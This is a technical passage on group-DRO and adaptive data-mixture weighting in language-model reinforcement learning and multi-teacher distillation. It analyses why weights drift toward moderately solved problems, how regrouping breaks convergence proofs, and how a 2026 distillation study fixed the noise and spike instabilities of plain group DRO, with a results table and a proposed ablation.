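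In the main experiment, however, the weights shifted towards problems with success rates of 60% to 90%, rather than those the model failed most often. This can happen because a high failure rate does not necessarily produce a high loss. Suppose a model writes four solutions to a problem and one is correct. After subtracting the average reward from each reward, the four values sum to zero. If all four solutions are wrong, every value is zero. The reward part of the loss is therefore zero in both cases when the model starts its update, however hard the problem is. It changes only as the model moves away from the version that wrote the solutions, and a separate penalty grows as the model moves away from its starting point.

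Varying the number of solutions per problem worked about as well, without giving hard problems more weight in the objective. It is meant to reduce noise in the gradient. For a fixed total number of solutions, the noise is lowest when each problem's share is proportional to the square root of its variance. Suppose two equally common groups of problems have variances of 1 and 9. Using four solutions per problem in both groups gives an average variance of (1/4 + 9/4)/2 = 1.25. Using two in the first group and six in the second gives (1/2 + 9/6)/2 = 1, a 20% reduction for the same computation.

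### What goes wrong when groups change

Panaganti and colleagues prove that the averaged parameters approach the minimax solution if the groups are fixed and the losses are convex and bounded. They state that neural networks don't satisfy these assumptions and offer the theorem as an idealised explanation. Changing the groups causes another problem, even with a perfect training oracle.

If the groups' members change between rounds, only the first part of the earlier convergence proof still holds. That part bounds the regret for any sequence of bounded losses. The second part requires each L_i to be the same function in every round. Otherwise S_i/T is an average over different sets of problems, so it is no longer the mixture's loss on any dataset, and there is no single optimum V to compare it with.

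For example, suppose one model has a loss of 0.9 on problem A and 0.1 on problem B, and the next has 0.1 on A and 0.9 on B. If training alternates between these models and the problems are regrouped by their current losses, the "hard" group has an average loss of 0.9. But an even mixture of the two models has a loss of 0.5 on each problem.

Worst-group accuracy is also hard to interpret when the groups change during training. If the hardest group contains only problems with success rates below 10%, its success rate stays below 10% until the group is empty, because problems leave as soon as the model learns to solve them. A trainer can avoid this by measuring difficulty once with the starting model and keeping those groups fixed for evaluation, even if the training groups change.

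### Subject areas in distillation

Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher. In *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter student to imitate three teachers, which specialise in mathematics, programming and following instructions respectively. The student writes an answer, and the loss is the average divergence between its next-word probabilities and those of the relevant teacher. Each batch contains only a few hundred answers per subject, so this loss is a noisy estimate.

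They first tried plain group DRO, which updated the weights of the three subjects at every step, and found three instabilities:

- **Misjudging the worst case.** The subject with the highest measured loss changed 52 times in 145 steps. Leaving out sudden spikes, the gap to the second-highest was smaller than one standard deviation of the noise in 54% of steps.
- **Spikes that take over the weights.** The programming loss briefly rose to about 30 times its usual level. The programming weight rose from 0.30 to 0.56 and stayed high until the end of training, even though programming was no longer the worst subject.
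- **Protecting the wrong subject.** The teachers' losses have different scales. With raw losses, all the weight eventually went to programming, although instruction following had slipped furthest from its own best level.

The multiplicative update explains why the spike lasted. The experiment divided each loss by its initial level and used a step size of 0.03. A single loss measurement at 30 times the initial level would multiply that dataset's weight by exp(0.9), or about 2.5, before rescaling, which would raise it from 0.30 to 0.51. If the other losses then exceeded that dataset's loss by 0.1 at every step, undoing the change would take 300 steps, but the whole training run had only 150.

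The new method has a fix for each instability. It makes only small changes when the differences between subjects are within the noise. It limits each measurement to between 0.61 and 1.65 times the recent median, and recalculates the weights from recent data instead of adding to the old weights. For the worst case, it uses the subject that has slipped furthest from its own best level. This worst-case adjustment can at most double the share a subject gets from a learning-progress rule, which favours subjects that still have far to go and are improving quickly.

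Chen, Lin and colleagues compared the methods on two benchmarks per subject. The table averages each pair, using the checkpoint with the best overall score in each run:

| Method | Mathematics | Programming | Instructions | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed mixture | 23.3 | 21.4 | 46.7 | 30.5 |
| Open-MOPD (balances text and follows the remaining gaps) | 24.7 | 22.4 | 49.0 | 32.0 |
| D³-MOPD (follows learning progress) | 24.8 | 22.6 | 48.8 | 32.1 |
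| Plain group DRO | 24.3 | 22.7 | 48.7 | 31.9 |
| New method | 26.4 | 23.4 | 48.9 | 32.9 |
| New method without the worst-case part | 26.0 | 23.3 | 49.4 | 32.9 |

Programming had the lowest score throughout. The new method raised it by 2.0 points over the fixed mixture and 0.8 over D³-MOPD, and raised the mean by 2.5 and 0.8 points. Plain group DRO was slightly better than D³-MOPD on programming and slightly worse on the other two subjects, as one might expect of a minimax method. But group DRO sampled the subjects in fixed proportions and weighted their losses, so the extra noise from weighting also affected its results.

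Removing the worst-case part lowered the programming score by about 0.1 and left the mean almost unchanged. Removing the adjustment for noise lowered the mean by 0.6, and removing the limit on spikes lowered it by 0.3. Each of these reduced versions was trained only once, while the other trained methods had three runs, so the worst-case part could still have a small effect in either direction.

When Chen, Lin and colleagues replayed one run's measurements, the worst-case part raised the average share allocated to the subject that had slipped furthest from 0.28 to 0.38. In a separate test, they added noise to the programming teacher's predictions. After 30 steps, the new method had lower training losses than D³-MOPD on both programming and mathematics. This was a single short run with all the parts switched on, so it doesn't separate the effect of the worst-case part from that of the noise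 handling.

### The maximum or adaptive sampling?

Most of the reported gains probably come from adaptive sampling in general, which is any rule that changes the mixture in response to training. In reinforcement learning, the weights favoured problems the model could often solve, and varying the number of solutions worked about as well. In distillation, learning progress and noise handling account for nearly all of the improvement. DoReMi's final model used a fixed mixture, and its 1-billion-parameter proxy was worse than an ordinary model even on the worst case.

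The preference experiments are the strongest evidence for minimising the maximum loss, because the simulated groups were the same size and so equal weights weren't enough. But the experiments don't include an adaptive rule with a different aim, such as favouring whichever group was improving fastest, which might have done as well.

A direct comparison would use fixed groups and train four versions of the same model, with the same sampling method, noise handling and limits on the weights:

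1. Equal weights.
2. Weights that follow learning progress.
3. Weights that follow the highest excess loss.
4. The third version's average weights, held fixed throughout training.

Each version would need several runs, with the worst-group loss measured on new data. If the third beats the second on the worst group, the maximum matters. If the fourth does as well as the third, the benefit comes from finding a better mixture, and changing the weights during training adds nothing. The distillation study comes closest to this design, since its version without the worst-case part is a learning-progress rule with the same noise handling. However, it used only one run, which is too few to detect a difference of a tenth of a point.
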